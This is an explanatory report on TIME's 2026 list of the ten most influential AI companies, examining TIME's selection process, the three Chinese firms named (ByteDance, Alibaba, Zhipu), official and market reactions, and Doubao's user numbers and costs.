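# TIME's 2026 list of the ten most influential AI companies and the three Chinese firms on it

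## What TIME published and which companies it named

In late April 2026 the American news magazine TIME published "The 10 Most Influential AI Companies of 2026". Three of the ten are Chinese (ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu), six are American (OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and Hugging Face) and one is French (Mistral). TIME had named influential companies every year since 2021 and influential people in AI since 2023, but this was its first list of AI companies.

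Most of the ten are known for large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce code. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses such a model to run Doubao, a chat assistant popular in China. Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models and lets anyone download most of them. Zhipu, a much smaller Beijing company whose shares trade in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas, makes the GLM models. Hugging Face is the exception, since its main business is a website where other people store and share their models. According to the technology news site TechNode, the list is mixed because TIME considered companies' wider effect on industry and society as well as their models' performance.

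TIME does not seem to have ranked the ten companies. TechNode listed them without positions, beginning with ByteDance and Amazon and placing OpenAI fourth. Alibaba (2026) had reason to advertise a high position but wrote only that it was "one of" the ten. *Time's First AI A-List* (2026), gentic.news' AI-written digest of a South China Morning Post report, refers to a ranking, as does some other coverage, but the digest gives no positions either.

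TIME probably published the list on 27 April, New York time. Its index page for the series dates the list 29 April, but the article's web address contains 27 April. The address is probably the better guide, because several other articles on the index show a date later than the one in their address, by as much as six days, and never an earlier one. The companies' announcements also fit 27 April, although TIME may have told them in advance. Zhipu AI's *智谱入选《时代》“2026年最具影响力的10家人工智能公司* (2026), a notice on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, went out at 05:37 UTC on 28 April, or 1:37 a.m. in New York. Alibaba issued its statement the same day. Hugging Face's chief executive responded on 30 April with *Great to be included in the @TIME 10 Most Influential AI Companies* (Delangue, 2026), which also promoted open-source AI.

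### Where the list sits among TIME's other lists

The AI list is one of TIME's twenty Industry Leaders lists, each of which names ten companies in one sector. The sectors range from hardware, finance and energy to food and drink. Thompson (2026), in *See which companies made Time’s 2026 most influential list and why*, described the lists as new this year and as an expansion of the magazine's flagship issue. That issue, TIME100 Companies, is a yearly list of 100 influential companies from all industries, and its sixth edition came out on 30 April 2026. The flagship and sector lists are separate honors. Sesame Workshop, which makes the children's program *Sesame Street*, received both, with its sector honor in the Wellness category.

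In *How We Chose the TIME100 Companies of 2026*, TIME's editor in chief, Jacobs (2026), counted 205 companies across 20 sectors in the whole edition. This total appears to combine 20 sector lists of ten with the five companies outside the main hundred that received Impact Awards. That inference is fairly safe, but it holds only if every company among the hundred is also on a sector list and no company is on two. Jacobs's mention of Amazon among the companies "on this list" supports it, because Amazon is not one of the hundred.

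Six of the ten AI companies are also among the hundred on the main list, which TIME (2026) published in a press release: Alibaba, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. ByteDance is not on the main list, but its subsidiary TikTok is. Amazon, Hugging Face and Zhipu are absent. Zhipu is therefore in TIME's 2026 edition only because of the new sector lists, while Alibaba would have been included without them. Fung noted in *Alibaba Clinches Back-to-Back Spot on TIME100 Most Influential Companies List* that this was Alibaba's second consecutive year on the main list.

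Conversely, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the Chinese technology groups Huawei and Tencent are among the hundred but not among the ten. TIME had a separate list for hardware, which may explain why Nvidia and Huawei are not among the ten. This explanation is less obvious for Tencent, which develops its own language models.

Two other TIME honors are easy to confuse with the April list of companies. The Impact Award for AI went to Waystar, which sells payment software to healthcare providers. In late August, TIME (2026) announced the TIME100 AI, its annual list of 100 people in the field. According to The Paper's *《时代》2026年度AI百大人物* (2026), it included the heads of all three Chinese companies: Liang Rubo of ByteDance, Wu Yongming of Alibaba and Zhang Peng of Zhipu. Alibaba (2026) counted Wu's selection as its third honor from TIME in a year.

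### Terms used in comparing AI companies

Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Running the trained model to answer a user is called inference. Training and inference both need AI accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. Companies record spending on chips and data centers as capital expenditure, the accounting category for lasting assets.

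A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word or part of a longer one. An English article of 750 words is roughly 1,000 tokens. If a company charges $3 per million tokens, writing that article costs the customer about a third of a cent. Companies both charge for their models and report their use in tokens, and the unit has become ordinary business vocabulary in China. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026) reported in April that Chinese now has its own word for it, *ciyuan*.

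An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Mistral*, a profile for TIME's main list, Ostrovsky (2026) uses the more common name "open-source AI" for models that anyone can download, modify and run. That name is a little generous, because many makers publish the weights but not the training data. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers reach it through an app or a paid service. eHangzhou's *Hangzhou tech company CEOs make TIME100 AI list* (2025) described closed models as the choice of the top American firms.

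A bank that wants a model to sort customer complaints can download an open-weight Qwen model, run it on its own servers and train it further on old complaints, so no customer's letter leaves the building. With a closed model, the bank has to send each letter to the model's maker and pay for each reply. The bank's retrained version of Qwen would be a derivative model, meaning one made by altering someone else's open-weight model. Counts of derivatives give some idea of how much developers build on a model family, but little idea of how many people use the results. Developers can also borrow from a stronger model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Because this requires only the answers, it works with closed models too.

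App use is usually measured in active users, the people who used a product at least once in a given day, week or month. If seven people each open an assistant on a different day of the week, it has seven weekly active users and one daily active user. AASTOCKS's *ByteDance, KNOWLEDGE ATLAS & BABA-W Join TIME's List* (2026) repeated TIME's figures for Doubao of more than 155 million weekly users and, during the Chinese New Year holiday in February, more than 100 million daily users. Because the daily figure is a holiday peak, dividing it by the weekly figure would not give the share of Doubao's users who open it on a normal day.

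### The ten companies and the reasons for choosing them

TIME gave a reason for choosing each company, and these reasons reached the wider public mostly through company statements and press reports of varying quality. Alibaba quoted TIME directly. AASTOCKS, a Hong Kong financial news service, published a machine-translated paraphrase, and CGTN (2026), part of the Chinese state broadcaster, gave one short sentence covering all three Chinese firms. The reason for Amazon comes from *2026 AI Leaders & Power Shifts*, a machine-written summary that is less trustworthy than the other sources.

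The reasons for choosing Alphabet and Mistral come from TIME's main list of 100 companies, which covered both at more length. Google's *Alphabet is one of TIME's 100 most influential companies of 2026* (2026) quoted the magazine's cover story on Alphabet, and Ostrovsky wrote the profile of Mistral. None of these accounts includes TIME's specific reason for choosing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Hugging Face.

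| Company | Home country | Main AI product | Open-weight or closed | TIME's reason, in brief | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | China | Doubao assistant | Mainly closed | Brought an AI assistant to a mass market | AASTOCKS |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen models | Mainly open-weight | "A dominant force in open-source AI" | Alibaba |
| Zhipu | China | GLM models | Mainly open-weight | Advanced models on Chinese computing platforms; results near those of leading US models | CGTN; AASTOCKS |
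| OpenAI | United States | ChatGPT assistant | Mainly closed | Not quoted | |
| Alphabet | United States | Gemini assistant and models | Mainly closed | Early bets on chips, cloud and research paid off (main list) | Google |
| Meta | United States | Meta AI assistant, Llama models | Llama is open-weight | Not quoted | |
| Amazon | United States | Cloud computing, Trainium chips | Own models mainly closed | Trainium chips power OpenAI and Anthropic | *2026 AI Leaders & Power Shifts* |
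| Anthropic | United States | Claude assistant and models | Closed | Not quoted | |
| Mistral | France | Models that customers can run themselves | Mainly open-weight | Made openness a business strategy (main list) | Ostrovsky |
| Hugging Face | United States | Website for sharing models | Hosts other makers' open-weight models | Not quoted | |

According to gentic.news, TIME said that the American companies as a group had spent billions on models and computing infrastructure. That is true of Amazon and Alphabet but hardly of Hugging Face, which the digest counted among the six American companies without naming it, so the statement does not supply the missing reasons for their selection.

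There is better evidence for the three Chinese companies, each of which TIME credited with something different. TIME based ByteDance's case on the number of people who use Doubao, and concluded from it that China was among the first places where AI assistants reached the mass market. It based Alibaba's on what other developers do with its models. AASTOCKS gave TIME's figures as more than 1 billion downloads of Qwen and over 200,000 derivative models, and Alibaba added that TIME had named Airbnb and Pinterest as companies whose operations Qwen supports. We can't tell which of the two companies has more influence by comparing users with downloads, since one person can download a model many times and a single download can serve a whole company.

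AASTOCKS and CGTN reported TIME's reason for choosing Zhipu differently. AASTOCKS reported that the GLM-5 model had beaten Google's Gemini 3 Pro on certain benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and had come close to the Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time in coding and multi-step tasks. CGTN left out the benchmarks and emphasized China's domestic computing platforms. As a state broadcaster, CGTN could be expected to favor the theme of self-reliance in chips, but it probably did not invent the emphasis, since *2026 AI Leaders & Power Shifts* also connected TIME's choice with Huawei's chips. Most likely TIME's entry covered both points and each outlet kept the one that suited its readers.

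A smaller discrepancy concerns TIME's description of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba quoted TIME as calling it "the world's most popular open-source model family", whereas in AASTOCKS's version it is one of the most popular. The stronger wording is probably TIME's, because Alibaba put the phrase in quotation marks and AASTOCKS's version went through a translation.

Some of this is already out of date. In August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, 50% more than in April. In September, Nvidia bought Hugging Face for $13 billion, less than five months after TIME included Hugging Face on its AI list and left Nvidia off. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) covered the acquisition and an industry debate over whether the site, which has served every chipmaker's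 customers, will now favor Nvidia's hardware.

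## How TIME chose the companies and how the choice was used

For most editions since 2022, TIME has described in a few sentences how it chose companies for its main list of 100. It probably chose the ten AI companies the same way. Jacobs wrote that one editor, Emma Barker Bonomo, led the whole 2026 edition, including the sector lists, and Sesame Workshop, which made both the main list and a sector list, mentioned only one evaluation. However, TIME does not explicitly say in its descriptions that the procedure covered the sector lists.

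### From nominations to a list

TIME starts by collecting names. In its 2026 press release, it wrote that it had asked for nominations across sectors. A year earlier, its editors had requested "suggestions and applications" (TIME, 2025). Anyone TIME consults can suggest a company, but an application comes from the company or someone acting for it.

TIME then polls its own editors and correspondents around the world and asks outside experts for advice. Its accounts do not name the experts or give their number. The editors compare the candidates on several broad factors and make the final choice. Disney quoted nearly identical wording from TIME in 2024, so the procedure seems to have been stable for at least three editions.

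The fullest description of the selection process is in TIME's rules for applicants to the 2023 edition. Each company had to submit five short statements, covering what it did, why TIME should recognize it, what it planned next, and its policies on diversity and on sustainability. It also had to have reached a major milestone, such as a new product or an important partnership, between April 2022 and mid-June 2023. TIME's editors and reporters reviewed the applications, sometimes with professional judges, and could interview the candidates.

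The 2023 rules also explained each of the six factors, which TIME's shorter accounts do not. TIME (2022) had named the same six. By 2025 TIME named only four, and Sesame Workshop listed the same four for 2026.

| Factor | TIME's explanation in 2023 | Still named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How newsworthy the company's work is | No |
| Impact | How many people's lives it affects | Yes |
| Innovation | What distinguishes it from others in its industry | Yes |
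| Leadership | Whether other companies follow it | No |
| Ambition | How compelling its goals are | Yes |
| Success | How well it serves its intended purpose | Yes |

Leadership, as TIME explained it, is close to what most people mean by influence, so it is odd that TIME stopped listing it as a factor. The change may have made little difference in practice. TIME chose Alibaba partly because other developers had built more than 200,000 models on Qwen, which fits TIME's explanation of leadership. The factors were probably more like prompts for the editors than a test that each company had to pass.

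The criteria also provide no common scale. Success depends on a company's purpose, so the editors can call Hugging Face a success as a website for sharing models and Amazon a success as a seller of computing power without comparing the two. Even if they measured impact by counting the people affected, they would have to decide whether someone who asks Doubao for a recipe counts as much as someone whose bank runs on Qwen.

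### Fees, sponsors and scores

Companies that applied to the 2023 edition paid $495 until late January, $695 until mid-February or $895 until the deadline on 1 March, though TIME could waive the fee for applicants in financial need. TIME's press release and Jacobs's letter for 2026 do not mention a fee. However, TIME (2024) also charged applicants to its Best Inventions list between $495 and $845 per category, so companies that applied in 2026 most likely paid a similar fee.

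The fee paid for a review, and TIME could choose companies that had never applied. It appears to have done so with Huawei and Zhipu. The 2023 rules barred applicants under US export controls or sanctions. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in 2019 and added Zhipu in January 2025. Huawei made the main list in 2025 and 2026, and Zhipu made the AI list. Neither company could have applied in its own name, and someone else must have proposed them, but only if TIME kept the rule after 2023.

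The $895 fee hardly matters for the ten AI companies. TIME's reporters did not need an application to notice OpenAI or Alphabet, and both can easily afford it. The fee is more likely to affect which very small companies the editors notice. The 2026 edition includes some of these, and Jacobs mentioned Fishwife and N8iv Beauty, startups with only a handful of employees.

TIME's press release names no sponsor for the 2026 lists. The online index of the lists carries a long text advertisement, last updated in July, from Ally, an American online bank, but this is not a sponsorship of the lists.

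TIME sells sponsorship around its lists, including to companies that later appeared on them. TIME's *Celebrating top women working on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported on a dinner in San Francisco that Meta presented, with vice presidents of Meta and OpenAI among the guests. Six days later, TIME held a breakfast with Meta in New York about AI in marketing. This does not show that Meta bought its place on the 2026 list, and a company of its size probably had little need to. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, saw no sign that Deloitte and the other sponsors of TIME's August list of people had affected who was on it.

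TIME also has a more general commercial interest in the lists. Companies publicize their places at their own expense, and honorees make good guests and speakers at TIME's events. Twenty sector lists produce many more honorees than a single list of 100. This gives TIME a reason to publish more lists, but not to favor any particular AI company.

TIME gave no scores or weights for its choice. It wrote in 2025 that "no single data point or financial metric" makes a company eligible and that it looked at a "mosaic of qualities". In its 2023 rules, TIME asked applicants to accept that such judging is subjective. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the list, find out which company came eleventh, or tell whether Zhipu's benchmark results counted for more than its work with Chinese chips.

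The State of AI objected to TIME's August list on the grounds that asking established people for recommendations partly measures whom the field would like to see recognized. The objection also applies to the April lists, since TIME again consulted outside experts. This method should benefit well-known companies most, but Zhipu's selection suggests that the editors did not rely on fame alone, at least not on fame among English-speaking readers.

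### Storytelling, and influence "for better and for worse"

In his letter on the 2026 edition, Jacobs emphasized "the power of narrative", which is not among the four factors. He saw it as a thread running through the companies, meaning that a company and its leader can keep describing a vision until other people catch up. His first example was Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent Alphabet, who told employees in 2016 that Google would become an "AI-first company". Alphabet reached a market value of $4 trillion in January 2026. Jacobs put the Gemini assistant's share of global AI traffic at roughly 25%, up from just under 6% in early 2025.

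This is weak evidence for the power of storytelling. Alphabet's results, in market value and traffic, would have made it a strong candidate whatever Pichai had said in 2016. If Gemini had failed, the same announcement would now look like a poor prediction. Jacobs conceded that Google's early attempts to catch up with OpenAI went badly.

Storytelling also probably did little to decide the AI list. The reasons TIME gave for choosing the three Chinese companies concern users, downloads, benchmark results and computing platforms, not a leader's vision. Jacobs was introducing an edition that also covers food, fashion and finance, and he developed his theme mainly through the three people on the covers: Pichai, the cosmetics founder Hailey Bieber and the YouTube star MrBeast. He was most likely describing what the cover stories had in common. But he added that TIME would "not underestimate the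 importance of telling a story" when choosing the next class of companies. If the editors follow that advice, companies whose leaders often speak to English-language media will have an advantage in 2027.

TIME wrote in its 2025 account that influence comes in many forms, "for better and for worse". Taken literally, this means that the editors can choose a company whose effect on the world they dislike, and that a place on the list is not an endorsement. Neither TIME's 2026 press release nor Jacobs's letter repeated the phrase. The press release instead praised the hundred companies for "helping chart an essential path forward". TIME's 2023 rules even called the chosen companies "award recipients", so it is not surprising that the companies also used the language of prizes.

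### Overlap with the main list

Six of the ten AI companies are also on the 2026 main list. TIME's 2025 list, which TIME (2025) published in full in a press release, also included six of the ten, but not the same six.

| Company among the AI ten | Main list, 2025 | Main list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet | No, but its subsidiary Waymo | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
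| ByteDance | Yes | No, but TikTok |
| Hugging Face | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | No |

TIME may choose a whole company or only one of its subsidiaries or brands. In 2025 it chose ByteDance as a whole. In 2026 it put TikTok on the main list and put ByteDance on the AI list because of Doubao. In 2025 TIME chose Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and gave its Impact Award for AI to Google DeepMind, which is also part of Alphabet. In 2026 it chose Alphabet itself. TIME put the cosmetics group e.l.f. Beauty on the main list in 2025, and a year later it chose Rhode, a brand that e.l.f. had bought in the meantime.

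TIME seems to pick whichever group, subsidiary or brand has the clearest story that year. This is reasonable in a magazine, but it makes comparisons between companies unreliable. ByteDance's absence from the main list does not mean TIME thought less of it than of Mistral, because TIME had chosen ByteDance's best-known product. Amazon's absence is harder to explain, since TIME put no part of it on the main list in 2026.

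The turnover across the whole list suggests that Amazon's absence does not mean much either. Only 13 of the 100 companies from 2025 were on the main list again in 2026, counting SharkNinja, which returned as SharkNinja Beauty. Walmart, BlackRock and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC all dropped off, and it is unlikely that all three lost most of their influence within a year. A better explanation is that TIME looks for companies with something new to report, as the 2023 rule that applicants needed a recent milestone suggests. It probably also wants variety from year to year. With so few companies returning, it is notable that Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all did.

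The main list groups companies by character or standing. Dallas Innovates' *Two Dallas Companies Land on TIME100 Most Influential* (2025) gave the categories as Leaders, Innovators, Disrupters, Titans and Pioneers, plus the Impact Award winners. In 2026 Alibaba was a Titan, along with Google, Netflix, SpaceX and Boeing. The sector lists group companies by industry, so a company such as Zhipu competes only with others in its field.

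Jacobs's total of 205 companies fits twenty sector lists of ten plus the five Impact Award winners, if every company on the main list is also on a sector list. If the main list of 100 were entirely separate, the total would be 305. TIME also counted award winners in 2025, when it described its 100 companies and five winners as 105 businesses. Fishwife, N8iv Beauty and Amazon are in Jacobs's edition but not among the hundred, which also fits a total of 205.

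On this reading, TikTok must be on one of the other nineteen sector lists, perhaps Media and Communications, and the total counts TikTok and its parent as two companies. The sum is also simplest if no company appears on two sector lists. TIME would then have had to assign each large group to a single sector. It put Amazon, which could easily have been listed under retail, in AI, and put Nvidia, Huawei and Tencent elsewhere. In that case, the ten are the most influential of the companies TIME classified under AI, and a company's absence is only weak evidence that TIME thought it unimportant in the field. The total could also be 205 by coincidence, if some companies had two sector places and an equal number of the hundred had none, but this seems less likely.

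### How the companies used their places

The companies quickly publicized the result, and most used it to promote what they were already selling. Alibaba published a statement on 28 April that quoted TIME's praise for its open-source models and for its attempt to build a "full-stack AI empire", meaning a business that includes chips, cloud computing, models and apps. The statement then promoted HappyHorse 1.0, which generates video, and HappyOyster, a world model (an AI system that simulates an environment), but quoted no praise from TIME for either.

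Alibaba also appeared on the main list, which came out two days later. Fung, writing for the company's news site, called this the first time that Alibaba had appeared on two distinct TIME rankings in the same year. This was true, but largely because TIME had introduced the sector lists that week. Alibaba had also been on the main list in 2025, when there was no AI list.

Alibaba's claim about Qwen also changed a little as the company repeated it. In its April statement, Alibaba quoted TIME as calling Qwen the most *popular* open-source family in the world. Fung wrote that it was the most widely *adopted*, citing its downloads and derivative models. In its August statement about Wu's place on the list of people, Alibaba called Qwen the most *downloaded*. Downloads are the easiest of the three to count, but they can't establish adoption, which implies that people went on to use the models.

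Zhipu had more reason to publicize the AI list because it was not on the main one. An automated summary described Zhipu's WeChat notice as promotional and lacking technical detail.

Mistral AI (2026) waited until 30 April and covered both honors in one post on X. It said it was proud because customers run its models "on their own terms, on their own infrastructure", which is Mistral's main selling point against companies with closed models. The post linked to TIME's profile of Mistral for the main list and drew about 18,000 views. Delangue's post about Hugging Face was promotional in the same way.

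Google's post announced Alphabet's place on the main list and didn't mention the AI list. Google had an obvious reason to prefer the main list, which came with a cover story about Pichai, and its place among ten AI companies was hardly news. The AI list was worth most to companies such as Zhipu and Hugging Face, which had no other TIME company honor that year and could now name themselves next to Alphabet and OpenAI.

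### The Chinese government's answer

A Shenzhen TV reporter asked about the list at a regular press conference held by China's foreign ministry on 8 May. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 8, 2026* (2026), the ministry's official English transcript, records the exchange. Before inviting Lin to respond, the reporter noted that three Chinese firms had "made the cut" and added that this was seen as strong testament to China's progress in AI.

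Lin replied that many AI rankings had recognized Chinese companies and products, including consumer apps and open-source language models. He listed China's strengths as large-scale application, a "full-stack layout" and open-source ecosystems, and called these "directly attributable" to the country's pursuit of self-reliant innovation. He did not mention TIME or any of the three companies.

The strengths match TIME's reasons fairly well. Doubao is an example of large-scale application, and Alibaba of the other two. The explanation is Lin's own. TIME judged the influence of individual companies, and its list contains no evidence about whether that influence came from national policy, competition between private firms or something else. The open-source models also fit awkwardly with self-reliance, because their makers release them for foreigners to use and modify, and part of Qwen's influence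 comes from developers outside China.

Lin then turned to trade, warning that countries that "try to fence out others" would isolate themselves. He most likely had American restrictions on chips and technology in mind. He also invited foreign companies to test themselves in the Chinese market. CGTN then asked about Western fears of a "China Shock 2.0", a new wave of Chinese high-tech exports. Lin answered that Chinese robots, AI and new drugs gave people in more countries access to affordable technology. Lin thus used TIME's list as an occasion to cite China's success in AI as an argument against trade barriers, a few days before President Trump was due to visit China.

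CGTN (2026) linked the list more closely to the policy than Lin did. It summarized Lin as saying that Chinese companies had appeared frequently in "major international" AI rankings and that this reflected the country's advances in independent innovation. In the transcript, Lin referred only to "many" rankings. CGTN also omitted the warning about fencing others out but kept the invitation to foreign companies, so its version sounds friendlier than Lin's. It added TIME's reasons for choosing the three firms, which Lin had not given.

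### Share prices next to the news

AASTOCKS's *ByteDance, KNOWLEDGE ATLAS & BABA-W Join TIME's List of 2026 Top 10* (2026) shows share prices next to the companies' names, with Zhipu up HK$51.50, or 6.3%, and Alibaba down HK$4.60, or 3.5%. The two shares moved in opposite directions, which counts against any simple claim that a place on the list raises a company's value. Readers of the Hong Kong financial press could still easily have concluded that investors had noticed the list.

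The timing also doesn't support a link between the list and the share price changes. AASTOCKS inserts current quotes into its articles, so the figures depend on when the page was last updated, not when the news came out. The short-selling data beside the prices are from 30 April, just after the market closed, and the price changes are probably from the same day. Zhipu had announced its selection at 1:37 p.m. Hong Kong time on 28 April, so investors had the rest of that day's trading and all of the next day to act on the news. Alibaba's place on the main list can't explain its fall on 30 April, because TIME released that list after the Hong Kong market had closed.

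An investment bank's forecast may also explain Zhipu's rise. The same page links to a report that Morgan Stanley had raised its target prices for Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong. The bank expected leading AI models to bring in at least $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. A revenue forecast gives investors a much more direct reason to buy than a magazine's list does, although the page does not establish that the forecast caused the rise.

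To detect an effect of the list on Zhipu's share price, an analyst would have to take the price change in the hours after the first announcement and subtract the change expected from movements in the whole market and in similar companies such as MiniMax. The analyst would also need to know how much Zhipu's shares move on days without news, since a 6% change might be normal. This method would not work for ByteDance, which is private and has no share price.

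## ByteDance: reaching users through the Doubao assistant

ByteDance already had an enormous audience when it launched its AI assistant, Doubao, in August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The company started in Beijing in 2012 with a news app, Toutiao, and became one of the world's largest internet companies through the short-video app Douyin and its international version, TikTok. Gordon (2025), in *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*, described Doubao as similar to ChatGPT, since it answers questions, runs searches and generates images and video. ByteDance's main advantage was that it could promote such an app to most smartphone owners in China.

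### From Douyin to Doubao

Douyin had 1.03 billion monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to data from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, reported in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), an article on the news site ifeng. ByteDance wins users more cheaply than its rivals can by promoting Doubao to this audience, according to the AI-written digest of Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026). Three rival assistants, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and the health app Ant Afu, had larger advertising budgets than Doubao in 2025 but fewer users. The comparison probably overstates ByteDance's advantage a little, because it may count only purchased advertising and leave out the space in Douyin that ByteDance gave to Doubao and could have sold.

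After promotion brought people to Doubao, ByteDance gave them many reasons to keep using it. DoNews' *豆包专业版上线* listed free functions including web search, questions about photos, image and video generation, meeting notes, and voice and video calls. Doubao also understands Chinese dialects. Being able to speak to the app makes it easier for people who dislike typing, and *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), described students and older people as most of Doubao's users. Caixin credited the voice and video features with Doubao's lead in engagement and retention.

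ByteDance also connected Doubao to its other businesses. Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reported that since October 2025 the assistant has been able to answer with "product cards" that link to goods and local services on Douyin. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE introduced a phone with a built-in assistant that can operate other apps.

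The biggest promotion came on 16 February 2026, during the Spring Festival Gala, one of China's most-watched programs, which celebrates the Lunar New Year. ByteDance spent 1 billion yuan (about $146 million) on an exclusive partnership with the show and gave away more than 10,000 devices that ran on Doubao's models. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 4.5 billion yuan on subsidies for their own AI apps over the holiday. ByteDance said Doubao handled 1.9 billion AI queries during the broadcast, according to *ByteDance's AI Chatbot Doubao Wins China Holiday Battle with 100 Million Users*, a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat.

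AICPB, a firm that tracks Chinese chatbots, warned afterwards that Doubao would have trouble keeping its holiday users. It thought Qwen had done better by giving people something practical to do, such as ordering bubble tea. Doubao's daily use fell after the Gala, but its monthly users rose from 227 million in December to 345 million in March, so the holiday seems to have brought in many people who stayed.

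### One user's session and what it costs

Suppose a woman watches a noodle recipe on Douyin, sees a promotion for Doubao and installs it. She photographs the vegetables in her kitchen, asks what she could cook, then asks four more questions about the recipe. With its last answer, Doubao shows her a card for a wok sold through Douyin. If she buys it, ByteDance earns a commission.

The app resends the whole conversation to the model with every new question, so in a session of five questions the model reads the photo five times and the first answer four times. If the photo takes up 1,000 tokens, each question 100 and each answer 400, the model reads 10,500 tokens and writes 2,000 over the session.

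The Securities Times article *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) lists ByteDance's prices for its strongest model, Doubao 2.1 Pro. Businesses pay 6 yuan per million input tokens, 30 yuan per million output tokens, and 1.2 yuan per million for input that the model has already processed and stored. In this example, 7,400 of the 10,500 tokens are stored input, so the session would cost a business about 0.09 yuan, or a little over one US cent. It probably costs ByteDance less, because list prices normally include a margin and free users get a less advanced model, Doubao 2.1 Turbo.

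One cent per session is still a lot for a free app of this size. More than 200 million people used Doubao each day in the first half of 2026, yet the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to figures that 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) took from the Chinese technology outlet LatePost. That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. If every user had one session like the cook's, the day's bill at list prices would be about 17.5 million yuan. In *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 龙 reports that LatePost put the real cost of computing at tens of millions of yuan a day.

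The same article cited a much higher estimate from Guolian Minsheng Securities, 132 million to 240 million yuan a day. The brokerage published it in May, when ByteDance's latest figure for its models' daily usage was 120 trillion tokens. The range is exactly what 120 trillion tokens would cost at 1.1 to 2 yuan per million. If the brokerage calculated it that way, the estimate is too high for the free app, because the 120 trillion also includes tokens that businesses pay for.

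### How many people use Doubao

TIME's figure of more than 155 million weekly users was probably four months old when the magazine published it. KrASIA's *Doubao tops China’s AI app rankings* (2025) reported the same number on 29 December, citing QuestMobile's count for that month.

Caixin gave two figures for Doubao's monthly users in December 2025, 172 million in one article and 227 million in another. The lower figure most likely describes an earlier month, because Caixin published it on 29 December, before the month was over. The weekly count also fits the higher figure better. It would be 90% of 172 million monthly users, a very high share for a free app that many people were still trying out, but 68% of 227 million. Gordon's figure of 157 million monthly users, from early December, is probably older than either.

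The daily figures are harder to reconcile. AICPB found that Doubao passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, about four times its level in early February, which implies roughly 25 million before the holiday. But Caixin wrote that Doubao had already peaked above 100 million daily users by December, counting several platforms, and AFP's *All-in on AI* (2026) gave the same round number two days before the Gala. If only 25 million people had used Doubao each day, its 155 million weekly users would have opened it on little more than one day a week on average. AICPB may have counted only the phone app, but its figure for early February still looks too low. TIME was therefore right that Doubao had over 100 million daily users at Lunar New Year, though it had probably passed that level before the holiday.

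By September 2026 Doubao had 419 million users, about a third of the people in China who use the mobile internet, according to 凤凰网科技's *红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). This figure seems to include people who reach Doubao through mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside other apps. Some of the increase since the first half of the year may come from this broader definition.

| Period | Doubao users | Type of count | Reported by |
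|---|---|---|---|
| Probably autumn 2025 | 172 million | Monthly | Caixin |
| December 2025 | 155 million | Weekly | KrASIA; repeated by TIME in April 2026 |
| December 2025 | 227 million | Monthly | Caixin |
| 16 February 2026 | Over 100 million | Daily, holiday peak | Asharq Al-Awsat |
| March 2026 | 345 million | Monthly | 虎嗅网 |
| First half of 2026 | 382 million | Monthly | 凤凰网科技 |
| First half of 2026 | Over 200 million | Daily | 凤凰网科技 |
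| September 2026 | 419 million | Total, each person counted once | 凤凰网科技 |

Doubao has gained users, but use per person has fallen. In September the average user opened it 72 times for a total of 132.5 minutes, or less than two minutes each time. Opens were down 6.1% from a quarter earlier and time was down 7.8%, while both rose for the rival assistant DeepSeek. People may be losing interest in Doubao, or its newest users may be less keen than the early ones and pull down the average without anyone cutting back.

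### Volcano Engine and the closed models

Doubao is also the name of the models behind the app. ByteDance charges businesses by the token to use these models through its cloud division, Volcano Engine, which had more than 1.1 million business and individual customers by June 2026. About 200 companies each used over a trillion tokens a year, twice the number of companies that did so at the end of 2025.

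ByteDance counted 120 billion tokens a day across its models in May 2024 and 180 trillion in June 2026, a 1,500-fold increase (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*). The count had reached 50 trillion by December 2025 and 120 trillion by early April 2026, shortly before TIME published its list.

This total is a poor measure of the assistant's popularity. If all 200 million daily users had a session like the cook's, they would use 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.4% of the June total. Even if web searches, which add long pages to the model's input, raised the average use tenfold, the share would be only 14%.

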